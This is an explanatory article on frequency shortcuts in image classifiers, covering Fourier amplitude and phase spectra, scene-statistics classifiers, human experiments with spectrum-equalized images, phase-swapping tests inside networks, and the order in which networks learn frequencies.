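# Frequency shortcuts in image classifiers and how to test for them fairly

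## Describing an image by frequency and orientation

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to a category, such as "zebra" or "street". Engineers train it on a large collection of labelled pictures, and training favours any rule that gets the labels right. The rule may use the shape of an animal or the layout of a scene. It may also use how much coarse or fine detail the pictures in a category tend to contain, which a person would hardly notice. A frequency shortcut is a small set of spatial frequencies (a measure of how coarse or fine detail is) that is enough for a classifier to assign a category.

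Researchers look for these shortcuts by filtering some of the detail out of an image and checking what a network can still recognise, often comparing it with people doing the same task. Both the shortcuts and the filters are easiest to describe with the Fourier transform, which rewrites a signal as a sum of waves.

### The Fourier transform and its spectrum

*Image Processing II* (Nayar, 2022), a lecture from a computer vision course at Columbia University, starts with a single sine wave. The wave has an amplitude (how far it swings), a frequency (how often it repeats) and a phase (where in its cycle it begins). Its period, the length of one repeat, is one divided by the frequency. The lecture then adds eight sine waves of rising frequency to get a fairly good copy of a square wave, a signal that jumps back and forth between two values. A perfect copy would take infinitely many sine waves.

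In an image the waves become gratings, patterns of soft-edged light and dark stripes, and each grating has an orientation as well as a frequency. For a square image of N by N pixels the transform is

$$F(u,v)=\sum_{x=0}^{N-1}\sum_{y=0}^{N-1} f(x,y)\,e^{-i2\pi(ux+vy)/N}$$

Here f(x,y) is the brightness of the pixel in column x and row y. The exponential represents a grating with u cycles across the image and v cycles from top to bottom. Multiplying the image by this grating pixel by pixel and summing the products gives F(u,v), a complex number that measures how well the two match. Its magnitude is the grating's amplitude, its squared magnitude is the power, and its angle is the phase. The amplitude measures how much of the grating the image contains, and the phase sets where the grating's light and dark bars lie, and so where edges fall. The amplitudes of all the gratings form the amplitude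 spectrum, and their phases form the phase spectrum. The inverse transform recovers the original image from these two spectra, so no information is lost.

An amplitude spectrum is usually drawn with zero frequency at the centre. The central point holds the sum of all the pixel values, in effect the overall brightness. A point's distance from the centre gives its spatial frequency, so (u,v) stands for √(u² + v²) cycles per image. Its angle gives the orientation, measured along the direction in which brightness changes, which is at right angles to the stripes. Upright stripes therefore appear on the horizontal axis and level stripes on the vertical axis. Each grating produces two dots, one on either side of the centre. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto explain that this is because (u,v) and (−u,−v) describe the same stripes and have equal amplitudes in any real image.

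Upright stripes with 8 cycles across an image 224 pixels wide, a common input size for classifiers, have a period of 224/8 = 28 pixels, 14 light and 14 dark. Their spectrum has one dot 8 steps to the left of the centre and another 8 steps to the right. Adding 8 cycles from top to bottom tilts the stripes to 45 degrees and raises the frequency to √128, about 11.3 cycles per image. Each cycle needs at least two pixels, so the frequency along either axis cannot exceed 112 cycles per image, the Nyquist frequency. The corners of the spectrum, where both axes reach this limit, are at about 158 cycles per image. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, number the rings of the spectrum this way, from 1 beside the centre to N/√2 in the corners for an image N pixels wide.

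Cycles per image is a suitable unit for a network because a network has no viewing distance. For a person, the size of the stripes on the retina matters, so vision scientists use cycles per degree of visual angle. If the 224-pixel image spans 8 degrees, the grating with 8 cycles has a frequency of 1 cycle per degree. If the viewer steps back to twice the distance, the image spans about 4 degrees, and the same grating has 2 cycles per degree but still 8 cycles per image. A doubling of frequency is called an octave, so the range from 4 to 32 cycles per image is three octaves.

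### How amplitude falls with frequency

Natural scenes contain much more contrast at coarse scales than at fine ones. *Visual adaptation and the amplitude spectra of radiological images* reports that, on average, amplitude falls roughly as 1/f, where f is spatial frequency. On a plot with two logarithmic axes, this relationship is a straight line with a slope of −1. Between 4 and 32 cycles per image, frequency rises eightfold, so amplitude falls by a factor of about 8 and power by a factor of about 64. Many vision scientists take the straight line as a sign of scale invariance, which *A toolbox for calculating quantitative image properties in aesthetics research* explains to mean that the spatial structure of a natural scene stays similar when one zooms in or out.

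The imbalance is smaller than a factor of 64 suggests, because the spectrum has many more fine gratings than coarse ones. The ring from 16 to 32 cycles per image has 16 times the area of the ring from 4 to 8, and under an exact 1/f rule each point in it has a sixteenth of the power. Every octave then has the same total power, so a classifier can get a substantial signal from high frequencies by pooling many of them, even though each one is weak.

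Single scenes can stray a long way from the average. *Photoreceptor-specific scene statistics reveal melanopic structure in natural environments* contains one scene with a slope of −0.20 and another with a slope of −1.74. With the flat slope, amplitude would fall only about 1.5 times between 4 and 32 cycles per image; with the steep one, about 37 times. (Those slopes come from the melanopic channel, the light to which the retinal pigment melanopsin responds, so an ordinary photograph of the same scene could give somewhat different values.)

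To measure the slope, *Fixation-related potentials during a virtual navigation task*, a study of people finding their way through a virtual environment, converted each frame to grey, took the 5-degree patch around the point of gaze, applied a window that fades towards the edges, and computed the Fourier transform. It then averaged the amplitudes over all orientations and fitted a straight line on logarithmic axes. A shallow line means relatively more fine detail. The averaging discards all information about angle, which can be informative. For example, a city street, with its upright walls and level kerbs, tends to have a spectrum with strong arms along both axes, which the slope doesn't capture.

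### Filters as masks on the spectrum

To filter an image, an experimenter computes its transform, multiplies each point by a number between 0 and 1, and transforms the result back. The grid of numbers is called a mask, in which 1 keeps a grating, 0 removes it, and anything between weakens it. Ordinary blurring does the same thing without computing a transform. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. This is called convolution, and Nayar derives the theorem that convolving an image is equivalent to multiplying its transform.

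Suppose the image is a photograph of a street, again 224 pixels wide.

- **Low-pass filter.** The mask is a disc around the centre. With a cutoff of 8 cycles per image, every grating with a period shorter than 28 pixels goes. What remains is a pale smudge of sky between two dark masses of buildings, with the road as a grey wedge below. Shop signs and window frames have gone.
- **High-pass filter.** The mask removes a disc and keeps the rest. With a cutoff of 32 cycles per image, thin outlines survive, along with brickwork, leaves and lettering, while the broad difference between bright sky and dark walls vanishes. The filter also takes out the average brightness, so experimenters commonly add a uniform grey to make the result visible.
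- **Band-pass filter.** The mask is a ring. Between 8 and 16 cycles per image it keeps gratings with periods of 14 to 28 pixels, which might catch the rhythm of a row of windows and reduce the parked cars to blobs.
- **Orientation filter.** The mask is a pair of opposite wedges, since each grating has a dot on both sides of the centre. Wedges around the horizontal axis keep upright structure such as lampposts, door frames and the corners of buildings. Kerbs, window sills and rooflines fade.

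Krishnamachari and colleagues give the usual account, in which low frequencies carry global structure and shape, and high frequencies carry local information such as edges. This works well enough as a rule of thumb, but an edge contains many frequencies. A square wave, with its sharp edges, is a sum of waves at many scales. Likewise, the corner of a building appears as a soft step in the low-pass image and a thin line in the high-pass image.

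How sharply the mask cuts off also affects the filtered image. A mask that drops abruptly from 1 to 0 at the cutoff leaves faint ripples beside strong edges, because a sharp-sided box in the frequency domain corresponds to an oscillating function in the image. A mask with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) profile avoids the ripples, but it has no exact cutoff and lets some of the unwanted frequencies through. Two laboratories that both report a low-pass filter at 8 cycles per image can therefore produce noticeably different pictures.

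### Image classifiers

Two kinds of neural network appear throughout the research on frequency shortcuts. A convolutional network slides small grids of numbers, called weights, over the image. Each grid is a filter as described above, except that training sets its values. Further layers do the same to the output of earlier layers, so units deep in the network respond to larger, more complicated patterns, and a final layer produces one score per category. ResNets are a standard example. A vision transformer, or ViT, cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. It then repeatedly mixes information between patches using an operation called attention, which computes how much each patch should draw on every other.

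Both designs are trained in much the same way. An algorithm runs labelled images through the network, computes a loss (a number that grows as the answers get worse), and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Both designs remain in use. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet with 25.6 million weights and a ViT with 22 million from scratch. They also tested much larger pretrained models, with up to 840 million weights, by adding a new final layer and leaving the rest unchanged.

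### Shortcuts and frequency shortcuts

The training loss depends on whether the network's answers are right, not on how it reached them. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. In its toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these images: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. The network used position. It did well on new images with the same arrangement, but did no better than chance once position no longer matched category.

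All three rules pass on more test images of the original kind, so exposing the problem requires an out-of-distribution test, which uses images that differ systematically from the training set. The shortcut also depends on the network's design. Geirhos and colleagues used a fully connected network, in which every unit receives every pixel, and they note that a convolutional network could not have learned this shortcut. Real photographs allow many other shortcuts. For example, cows mostly stand on grass, so a classifier that has learned to detect grass may miss a cow on a beach.

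A frequency shortcut relies on a cue in the image's spectrum that nobody would spot by looking through the training images. Researchers measure these shortcuts in different ways. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, keep only the 5% of frequencies that matter most to the network for one category. They diagnose a shortcut if the network still recognises that category and also assigns many images from other categories to it. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, drop the condition about other categories and test only whether enough of the category's own images still get the right label. Şirin and colleagues use the term more broadly. They say a network has a low-frequency shortcut if its accuracy depends heavily on the lowest frequencies and if removing some of those frequencies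 from both training and test images makes it more accurate. Because these definitions differ, a count of shortcuts under one is a poor guide to the count under another.

None of the three requires failure on new images, which Geirhos and colleagues include in their definition. A classifier may recognize a category from only a few frequencies without ever making errors because of it, so finding a frequency shortcut does not by itself show a problem.

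A zebra's stripes put extra energy into part of the spectrum, and a classifier that uses this energy is using a real property of the animal. Geirhos and colleagues take the same view of texture in general. They consider it an important attribute of an object, and see relying on it as a problem when the network ignores other attributes, such as shape, entirely. Texture bias means classifying by surface pattern when pattern and shape conflict. A network can also have a strong frequency shortcut and still use other information. In the 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues, a compact transformer, CCT, did better on whole images than on the few decisive frequencies alone, even in the categories where those frequencies came closest to being sufficient.

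A classifier that recognizes zebras by their stripes can fail when the stripes appear on something else. In the 2023 experiments by Wang and colleagues, a network labelled a person in zebra-patterned clothes "zebra" with high confidence. The frequency of a zebra's stripes also changes with distance. Stripes that repeat every 14 pixels in a 224-pixel image have a frequency of 16 cycles per image. If the same zebra is photographed from twice as far away, the frequency rises an octave, to 32 cycles per image. A rule tied narrowly to 16 cycles per image would therefore depend on how photographers frame zebras.

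Whether a frequency rule is sound therefore depends on how well it works when an image's spectrum changes but its category does not. Weather and cameras often cause such changes. In the grouping used by Şirin and colleagues, fog mostly alters low frequencies and blur mostly alters high ones, and a street in light fog is still a street. A filter can change the spectrum by a known amount without changing the category, as long as people can still recognize what the filtered image shows.

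## What amplitude and phase say about the category

An image's spectrum is related to its category, although a filter can change the spectrum without changing the category. Photographs of streets have, on average, a different amplitude spectrum from photographs of coasts, and for outdoor scenes the difference is large enough that a very simple program can sort pictures by it without locating any objects. This does not establish whether people or trained networks do anything similar.

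### Why coasts, streets and forests differ

In *Modeling the Shape of the Scene*, Oliva and Torralba (2001) set out to recognise a scene without first recognising the objects in it. They first asked 17 people to split 81 pictures by overall look into two groups, then four, then eight, without sorting by objects or by kinds of place such as beach and street. When explaining their groups, 77% of the people mentioned whether scenes were natural or man-made, and 83% mentioned whether they were open or enclosed. Oliva and Torralba settled on five properties, which they call the spatial envelope of a scene: naturalness, openness, roughness (whether its elements are small or large), expansion (how strongly parallel lines converge into the distance) and ruggedness (how far the ground departs from a flat horizon).

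All five affect the amplitude spectrum. The horizon on a coast is a long horizontal edge, so its energy lies along the vertical axis of the spectrum. Skyscrapers consist mostly of vertical edges, so their energy lies along the horizontal axis. A street has both kinds of edge, plus diagonals where kerbs and rooflines run towards the vanishing point. A forest has leaves and twigs at every angle and a lot of fine detail, so its energy spreads across all orientations and drops slowly towards high frequencies.

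To measure this, Oliva and Torralba averaged the power spectra of hundreds of pictures in each of eight categories, and fitted a separate line at each orientation:

$$E[A(f,\theta)^2 \mid S]\approx\frac{\Gamma_S(\theta)}{f^{\,\alpha_S(\theta)}}$$

The left side is the expected power at frequency f and orientation θ for pictures of category S. Γ is the energy at each orientation, and α is how steeply power falls as frequency rises. Power is the square of amplitude, so the usual 1/f fall in amplitude corresponds to α = 2. Oliva and Torralba found values of α near 1 for places full of texture and detail, and near 3 for scenes made of large objects with smooth edges. Between 4 and 32 cycles per image, power falls 8-fold when α is 1 and 512-fold when α is 3. Some categories, such as city centres and close-up views of urban buildings, have similar dominant orientations and differ mainly in α.

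### Sorting scenes by spectrum alone

The classifier that Oliva and Torralba built on these differences has very few parts. It adds up the power in 60 regions of the spectrum (five frequency bands at twelve orientations each), boils those 60 numbers down to a smaller set (16 for properties such as openness), and takes a weighted sum. This amounts to laying a template T over the spectrum:

$$\hat{s}=\iint A(f_x,f_y)^2\,T(f_x,f_y)\,df_x\,df_y$$

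The template T is positive where energy counts towards a property and negative where it counts against it. For naturalness, T is negative along both axes at medium and high frequencies, where buildings have most of their surplus energy, and positive on the diagonals.

Oliva and Torralba fitted the naturalness template to 2,000 pictures and tested it on about 5,000 others. It correctly classified 93.5% of them as natural or man-made. A version that added rough location information, by computing the spectrum separately in an 8-by-8 grid of overlapping windows, did no better. The errors make sense, since they included forests with straight upright trunks classified as man-made and heavily textured city scenes classified as natural. For the other four properties, the whole-image spectrum correctly sorted between 89% and 94% of new pictures.

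They then used three of the properties as coordinates and gave each picture the most common label among its nearest neighbours. One test had four natural categories (coast, countryside, forest and mountain) and another had four man-made ones (highway, street, city close-up and tall building). Average accuracy was 86% using the whole-image spectrum and 89% using the windows, compared with 25% for guessing.

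The test pictures were rather favourable, though. Observers had picked typical examples that looked alike, and Oliva and Torralba kept only those on which three observers agreed. Each test also started with the scene correctly labelled as natural or not. If the program had to make that classification first, with the error rate above, accuracy over all eight categories would be nearer 80%, assuming the two kinds of error are independent.

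The method gets much worse when categories share a layout. It distinguished indoor from outdoor scenes with 82% accuracy, where chance is 50%, partly because every natural scene was outdoors. On man-made scenes alone, accuracy fell to 75%. Rooms and streets both have many vertical and horizontal edges, and their slopes are close (α is about 2.5 indoors and 2.2 outdoors). Khan, Hayat and Porikli make the same criticism of such whole-image features in *Scene Categorization with Spectral Features*, noting that they can separate a beach from a forest but fail to distinguish between a bus station, a train station and an airport.

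Oliva and Torralba also compared how their templates and people ordered pictures. Observers put sets of 12 pictures in order, by openness for example, and the template's order correlated with theirs at 0.79 on average for natural scenes and 0.82 for man-made ones. Two observers' orders correlated with each other at 0.87 and 0.90, respectively. These correlations don't show whether people judge openness from something like the amplitude spectrum. People could judge it by seeing the horizon, and because the horizon also puts the energy on the vertical axis, their order would agree with the template's either way.

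### Swapping phase between two images

An experiment that Oppenheim and Lim published in 1981 pulls the two apart. Yıldırım (2026), in *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations*, describes it and builds on it. With a street and a coast as the two photographs, it goes like this:

1. Compute the Fourier transform of each photograph.
2. At every point (u,v), take the amplitude from the street and the phase φ from the coast, and combine them: $G(u,v)=|F_{\text{street}}(u,v)|\,e^{i\varphi_{\text{coast}}(u,v)}$.
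3. Apply the inverse transform to G, which gives a new picture.

People looking at such a picture recognise the image that supplied the phase, here the coast.

A square wave helps to explain why. It jumps from dark to light where all of its component sine waves rise together. Changing the amplitudes may make the jump gentler or sharper, but it stays in the same place because the waves still rise together there. Shifting each wave sideways by a random amount removes the jump, even though the amplitudes are unchanged. In the same way, the coast's edges survive in the swapped picture because it keeps the coast's phases. The street's amplitudes only change how strongly each grating contributes, and they were already fairly similar to the coast's, since most photographs roughly follow the 1/f rule.

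The swapped picture has the street's amplitude spectrum, so a program that uses only that spectrum must label it a street, as it would the original. But a person calls it a coast. The person is therefore relying on something other than the spectrum, even though the spectrum contains everything Oliva and Torralba's classifier needs.

### Rapid recognition in people

People might rely on a cruder cue when they glimpse an image than when they have time to look. Girard and Koenig-Robert (2011), in *Ultra-Rapid Categorization of Fourier-Spectrum Equalized Natural Images*, cite a finding that people's fast eye movements still favour pictures of faces after an experimenter has randomised the phases, which leaves only the amplitude spectrum to attract the eye. This suggests that the visual system can respond to amplitude alone, although looking towards a patch of face-like noise falls short of recognising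 a face.

According to *Animal detection in natural scenes* (Wichmann, Drewes and colleagues, 2010), Torralba and Oliva suggested in 2003 that a simple statistic of the power spectrum can predict whether an object is present in a natural scene. Wichmann and colleagues tested whether people rely on such a cue to spot animals. After three experiments, they judged it "exceedingly unlikely" that people use differences in power spectrum for rapid animal detection.

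An earlier poster from the same circle, *Classification of Natural Scenes* (2006), makes the argument clearly. Drewes, Wichmann and Gegenfurtner gave 400 images identical amplitude spectra. The algorithm that classified images by spectrum necessarily dropped to chance, while people did only slightly worse than before. I think which pictures people found easy is more telling.

The images that people sorted quickly and accurately in their original form stayed easy after their amplitude spectra were changed, so something other than the amplitude spectrum must have made them easy. Wichmann, Rosas and Gegenfurtner (2005), in *Rapid animal detection in natural scenes*, had already concluded that people rely on local features such as edges and contours.

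Equalising the spectra has a similarly small effect on whole scenes. Girard and Koenig-Robert cite a study by Joubert and colleagues in which people sorted natural from man-made scenes. Oliva and Torralba could make this distinction from the whole-image spectrum with 93.5% accuracy. But when Joubert and colleagues gave every picture the same averaged power spectrum, people's accuracy fell by only about 6%, although they also responded more slowly.

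Girard and Koenig-Robert ran their own experiment on nine people and one macaque. Two greyscale photographs, one with an animal and one without, appeared side by side for 400 milliseconds, and the viewer had to look at the animal. The experimenters first gave all the photographs the same mean brightness and RMS contrast (the standard deviation of the pixel intensities). They then replaced each photograph's power spectrum with the average for the whole set, with and without animals, and kept its phases unchanged.

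The people chose correctly 63.7% of the time, with individual scores from 55% to 80%, where guessing would give 50%. The monkey scored 67.5% on new pictures. It did about as well (68.4%) the first time it saw each pair, so it could not have been relying on remembering which picture had earned a reward.

People scored 63.7% on the equalised pictures and 90% on ordinary photographs in an earlier study by Kirchner and Thorpe, but the two sets of pictures also differed in difficulty. Girard and Koenig-Robert deliberately chose hard pictures, with animals that blend into the background and animal-free scenes that contain some other conspicuous object. Their nine participants never saw the same pictures in ordinary form, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from the spectra. The monkey allows a closer comparison, since it scored 76% on familiar equalised pictures and 80% on familiar ordinary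 ones in an earlier experiment. Even this small drop is ambiguous, because equalised pictures look degraded, and a degraded picture is harder to recognise whatever cue the viewer uses. Girard and Koenig-Robert therefore do not claim that amplitude contributes nothing.

The earliest reliably correct eye movements came after 100 milliseconds in the monkey and 140 milliseconds in people, almost the same as in earlier studies with ordinary photographs. If the fastest responses relied on the amplitude spectrum, removing it should have impaired them most.

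Equalising the spectrum of a whole picture leaves differences between its parts. The total energy at each frequency is fixed, but the phases still determine which areas are smooth and which are busy. Girard and Koenig-Robert blurred their equalised pictures with a cutoff of 6 cycles per image and showed them to five other people, without a time limit. They picked the correct side 76% of the time, even though they described 60% of their answers as pure guesses. The pairs they found clearest tended to be those that the monkey and the first nine people had got right. Coarse local structure may therefore matter a good deal in a quick glance, and these experiments count only against a cue averaged over the whole picture.

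Some of the differences between category spectra may also come from how photographers take pictures. Wichmann and colleagues warn that commercial collections of "natural" images may be less natural than researchers assume and, according to Girard and Koenig-Robert, suggest that depth of field is part of the reason. Photographers often blur the background to make an animal stand out. Blur removes high frequencies, so a collection of such portraits would have its own typical spectrum, and a classifier trained on it could learn to detect the blur.

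### Moving phase inside a network

There is some evidence that convolutional networks rely on amplitude more than people do. Yıldırım cites a 2021 study by Chen and colleagues that found this by combining the amplitude of one image with the phase of another. Khan and colleagues raised a scene network's accuracy on 67 indoor categories from 80.9% to 84.3% by adding "spectral features", but they computed those features from the network's internal activity, so we can't infer from the gain whether the network used the spectrum of the image.

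Yıldırım's own test, a single-author preprint from June 2026, carries the Oppenheim and Lim swap into the hidden layers, which lie between the input image and the final scores. The network processes images A and B from different categories, and Yıldırım stops at a chosen layer. Each number h in that layer has a magnitude, |h|, and a phase, φ(h). The swap combines A's magnitudes with B's phases,

$$\tilde h=|h_A|\,\varphi(h_B)$$

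and the network then finishes its calculation from this hybrid. If it answers with B's category, the prediction has followed the phase.

"Phase" has several meanings here. In PRISM2D, a network that uses complex numbers throughout, every internal value has a phase angle. An ordinary network uses real numbers, so the phase of a single value is just its sign. Yıldırım also applies a Fourier transform across a layer's spatial grid and swaps the resulting phases, which comes closest to the 1981 experiment.

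The test used 2,488 pairs of images from 100 categories. Yıldırım trained two small models, PRISM2D and GFNet, from scratch. GFNet filters its internal features in the frequency domain. ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 are larger, publicly available models. The table gives each model's ordinary accuracy, how often its prediction followed the phase or sign in the last block of layers, and what happened when each image kept its own phases or signs but received magnitudes averaged over many images.

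| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Followed phase or sign | Accuracy with averaged magnitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM2D | about 78% | 76% | near 78% |
| GFNet | about 78% | 75% | near 78% |
| ViT-B/16 | about 93% | 91% | above 90% |
| ResNet-50 | about 93% | 88% (before the ReLU) | near chance (after the ReLU) |

ResNet-50 at first seemed to be an exception because each of its blocks ends with a ReLU, an operation that sets all negative values to zero. Swapping signs between blocks did almost nothing, since there were no minus signs left to swap. When Yıldırım made the swap just before the ReLU, predictions in the late blocks followed the sign up to 88% of the time, which suggests that the network does not store the category entirely in magnitudes. The ReLU also explains the last cell of the table, because only magnitudes remain after it and averaging them away destroys the signal.

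A further control separated the average of each feature map (the grid of values that one filter produces) from its spatial pattern. The average is the zero-frequency term of the map's Fourier transform. Swapping only that term had no effect in ResNet-50 until the last few blocks. Immediately before the final pooling step, it transferred the category in 93% of cases, while swapping everything except the average did not. This result was almost inevitable, because pooling keeps only the average of each map. The earlier layers are more informative. Near the second block, swapping spatial phase transferred the category about 70% of the time, and the effect faded with depth. ResNet-50 therefore represents the category in the spatial arrangement of its features early on, and in their average strength by the final layers.

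Yıldırım also checked whether the magnitudes had become the same for every image, which would make following the phase trivial. The correlation of magnitudes between images stayed near 0.6. Randomising the phases cut accuracy from 78% to about 2%. In PRISM2D, keeping A's magnitudes but replacing B's phases with those of a third image, C, moved the prediction to C's category in 76% to 84% of cases.

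When the swap was done on raw pixels, by contrast, the small networks followed the phase only about 14% of the time, although people looking at such pictures recognise the phase image. Yıldırım concludes that the networks build their phase code internally. The networks did not necessarily follow the amplitude the rest of the time, since a network given such an odd picture may well name a third category.

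The phase of a hidden feature also differs from the phase spectrum of the image. Suppose a hidden unit is positive when a picture contains a lot of fine detail and negative when it contains little. The unit's sign then depends on the image's amplitude spectrum, so swapping signs between images would also transfer a frequency shortcut. Yıldırım links magnitude to texture and phase to shape, but calls this only a loose analogy where the "phase" is a sign. The experiment shows the form in which a network represents a category, but not which properties of the image produced that representation.

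Studies of people show the same gap between the information available and the information used. A template can sort natural from man-made scenes with 93.5% accuracy by amplitude alone, yet people categorize scenes almost as well when experimenters remove that information. A network trained on the same photographs could learn the template's rule or another that fits them equally well. To find out which, an experimenter has to change the frequencies in the image and see whether the network's label changes.

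## Which frequencies a network learns first

The order in which a network learns the rules that fit its training photographs affects which one it ends up using. Once a rule gets most of the labels right, little loss remains, so the network is less likely to learn another. Most of the evidence for the common claim that networks learn low frequencies first concerns a different kind of frequency from the one in an image's spectrum.

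### Two meanings of frequency

A classifier is a function that turns an image into scores. The frequency of this function describes how rapidly a score rises and falls as the image gradually changes. It differs from spatial frequency, which describes how often light and dark alternate across a single image.

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, studied the frequency of the function. They trained a six-layer network to reproduce a curve made of ten sine waves,

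$$\lambda(z)=\sum_i A_i\sin(2\pi k_i z+\varphi_i)$$

where the input z is a single number between 0 and 1, and the waves have 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 cycles over that range. The network learned the slowest wave first and worked upwards, even when the fastest wave had ten times the amplitude of the slowest. Rahaman and colleagues call this spectral bias. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) puts it more formally: if the network's remaining error is written as a sum of waves, the slow ones shrink sooner during training. The 2018 experiment is still the standard illustration, and *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) presents it in detail.

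Networks learn slow oscillations first partly because fast ones need finely tuned weights. When Rahaman and colleagues made small random changes to a trained network's weights, the fast oscillations degraded most. Fast oscillations also need larger weights, which gradient descent (the repeated small adjustments that reduce the loss) builds up only gradually.

Spectral bias does not imply a preference for blurry image content. Suppose a classifier's score is the strength of one fine grating, with 100 cycles across the image. The score rises linearly with the grating's contrast, so the function is very smooth, although it depends entirely on fine detail. Now suppose instead that the label flips each time the image's average brightness rises by one grey level. This function oscillates very fast, but it uses only the zero-frequency term, the coarsest information in the image. Spectral bias predicts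 that a network will learn the grating rule more easily than the brightness rule.

The two kinds of frequency could still be linked in practice. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2022), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, varied both of them on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels wide in ten categories. They corrupted the training labels by moving some probability from the correct category to the others. The amount for an image X was

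$$S(X)=\alpha\,(1+\sin(2\pi f\,\langle X,F_k\rangle))$$

Here F_k is a grating with image frequency k, the angle brackets measure how much of that grating the image contains, α sets the size of the corruption, and f is the frequency of the function. With f fixed, the network fitted the corruption most easily when k was low but not zero.

The link between the two frequencies is real, but Fridovich-Keil and colleagues do not determine its cause. Natural images vary a lot in their coarse gratings but little in their fine ones, so corruption tied to a fine grating may barely differ between images, leaving the network little to learn. Coarse gratings may also be easier because the training images cover that range of variation more densely, or because the convolutional design favours them. The first two explanations depend on the training images, so a different collection could produce a different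 preference.

### The most distinctive class comes first

Spectral bias is one form of simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple patterns that work before more complicated ones. The idea is circular if "simple" just means whatever the network learned first. Wang and colleagues (2023) avoided this by building images whose difficulty they could rank in advance. They predicted that a network would first learn the class with the most distinctive frequencies, whether those were low or high.

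They divided the spectrum of a 32-by-32-pixel image into four bands, from B1 (lowest) to B4 (highest), and made four datasets, each built around a different band. They generated each image by drawing at least eight frequencies at random from the bands allowed for its class, with low frequencies more likely, as in natural images. The dataset built around B4 had the following classes.

| Class | Bands it may contain | Fixed pattern of eight diagonal gratings |
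|---|---|---|
| C0 | B1, B2, B3 | yes |
| C1 | B1, B2, B3 | no |
| C2 | B1, B2, B3, B4 | no |
| C3 | B4 only | no |

People can pick out C3 easily and C0 fairly easily, but they struggle to tell C1 from C2. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on each dataset and tracked the F1 score of every class over the first 500 training steps. F1 combines precision, the share of images assigned to a class that belong to it, with recall, the share of a class's images that are labelled correctly. C3 had the highest F1 score early on in all four datasets, generally followed by C0. AlexNet, VGG16 and a smaller ResNet also learned C3 first.

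If the network always learned blurry categories first, it would have learned C3 last in the dataset shown above. But the result does not prove that the network used high frequencies. C2 can also contain B4, so C3 differs mainly in having nothing in the three lower bands. A network that used only coarse structure could recognise C3 by the absence of that structure. The experiment shows that the network learns distinctive classes first, whichever band they occupy, but it does not show which part of the spectrum the network uses to identify them.

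After training, Wang and colleagues removed two of the four bands from the test images. Class C2 was designed to span the whole spectrum, but the share of C2 images classified correctly changed by only −1 percentage point in the dataset built around B1 and +1 in the one built around B4. The network could therefore recognise C2 from half of the bands.

### Comparing the spectra of real categories

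Photographs have no such neat bands, so Wang and colleagues devised a measure of how a category's spectrum differs from the others in the same dataset. They call it the Accumulative Difference of Class-wise average Spectrum, or ADCS. At each frequency (u,v), they average the amplitude over all the images in a class to get E, and then compare the classes in pairs:

$$ADCS^{c_i}(u,v)=\sum_{c_j\neq c_i}\operatorname{sign}\big(E_{c_i}(u,v)-E_{c_j}(u,v)\big)$$

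The sign is +1 if class i has more energy than class j at that frequency, −1 if it has less, and 0 if they are equal. Suppose three classes have average energies of 5, 3 and 2 at one frequency. The class with 5 has more energy than both of the others, so it scores +2. The class with 3 has more than one and less than the other, so it scores 0. The class with 2 has less than both, so it scores −2. With ten classes, scores range from −9 to +9.

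ADCS records only the order of the averages, not the size of the differences between them, so energies of 500, 3 and 2 would give the same scores. It also does not account for how much images vary within a class, so a difference counts the same whether it is consistent or swamped by variation between individual photographs. Wang and colleagues caution against using ADCS directly to predict which class a network will learn first.

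They applied it to ImageNet-10, a ten-category subset of the much larger ImageNet collection. Zebras have more energy than most other categories at middle and high frequencies. Humming birds have less than the others across almost the whole spectrum, which would make sense if photographers tend to show them against a blurred background. (The paper's supplement contradicts this, attributing high energy at many high frequencies to humming birds.)

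During the first 1,200 training steps of a ResNet18, precision was generally highest for zebras and recall for humming birds. Wang and colleagues conclude that the network learned these two classes faster than the rest. However, they measured precision and recall on low-pass and high-pass versions of the test images. Filtering removes energy from every image, so a network that associates low energy with humming birds might give that label to many filtered images, which would raise recall even if the network could not recognise the bird. The results for ResNet50 and VGG16 are more convincing, because both precision and recall were generally higher for the two classes. Even so, two notable classes out of ten can only suggest that an unusual spectrum speeds up learning.

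### Amplitude before phase

A category's average amplitude spectrum leaves out phase. In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) compared how quickly networks learn from amplitude and from phase. They trained a small two-layer network to tell cotton from lace in greyscale patches of 16 by 16 pixels. During training, they tested it on new patches and on versions of those patches with the phases swapped between the two classes.

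At first the network did about equally well on both, so it must have been relying on amplitude. Later its performance on the swapped patches fell behind, so it had begun to use phase as well. A network can therefore learn an amplitude cue first and other cues later, and a test early in training may be a poor guide to what the finished network relies on.

To find out what phase costs to learn by itself, Ricci and colleagues trained new networks on altered patches:

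- **Flattened amplitudes.** They set every amplitude to one, so that only the phases could distinguish cotton from lace. Learning started much later.
- **Matched amplitudes.** They gave the lace patches the amplitudes of cotton patches and kept the phases of both. Amplitude again told the network nothing about the class, but the spectrum still fell with frequency as it does in natural images. Learning started much sooner than with flat amplitudes.

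A ResNet18 showed the same pattern on ten broad ImageNet categories and on classes from CIFAR-100, another collection of small photographs. The ordinary shape of the spectrum therefore makes phase easier to learn, even when that shape contains no information about the category.

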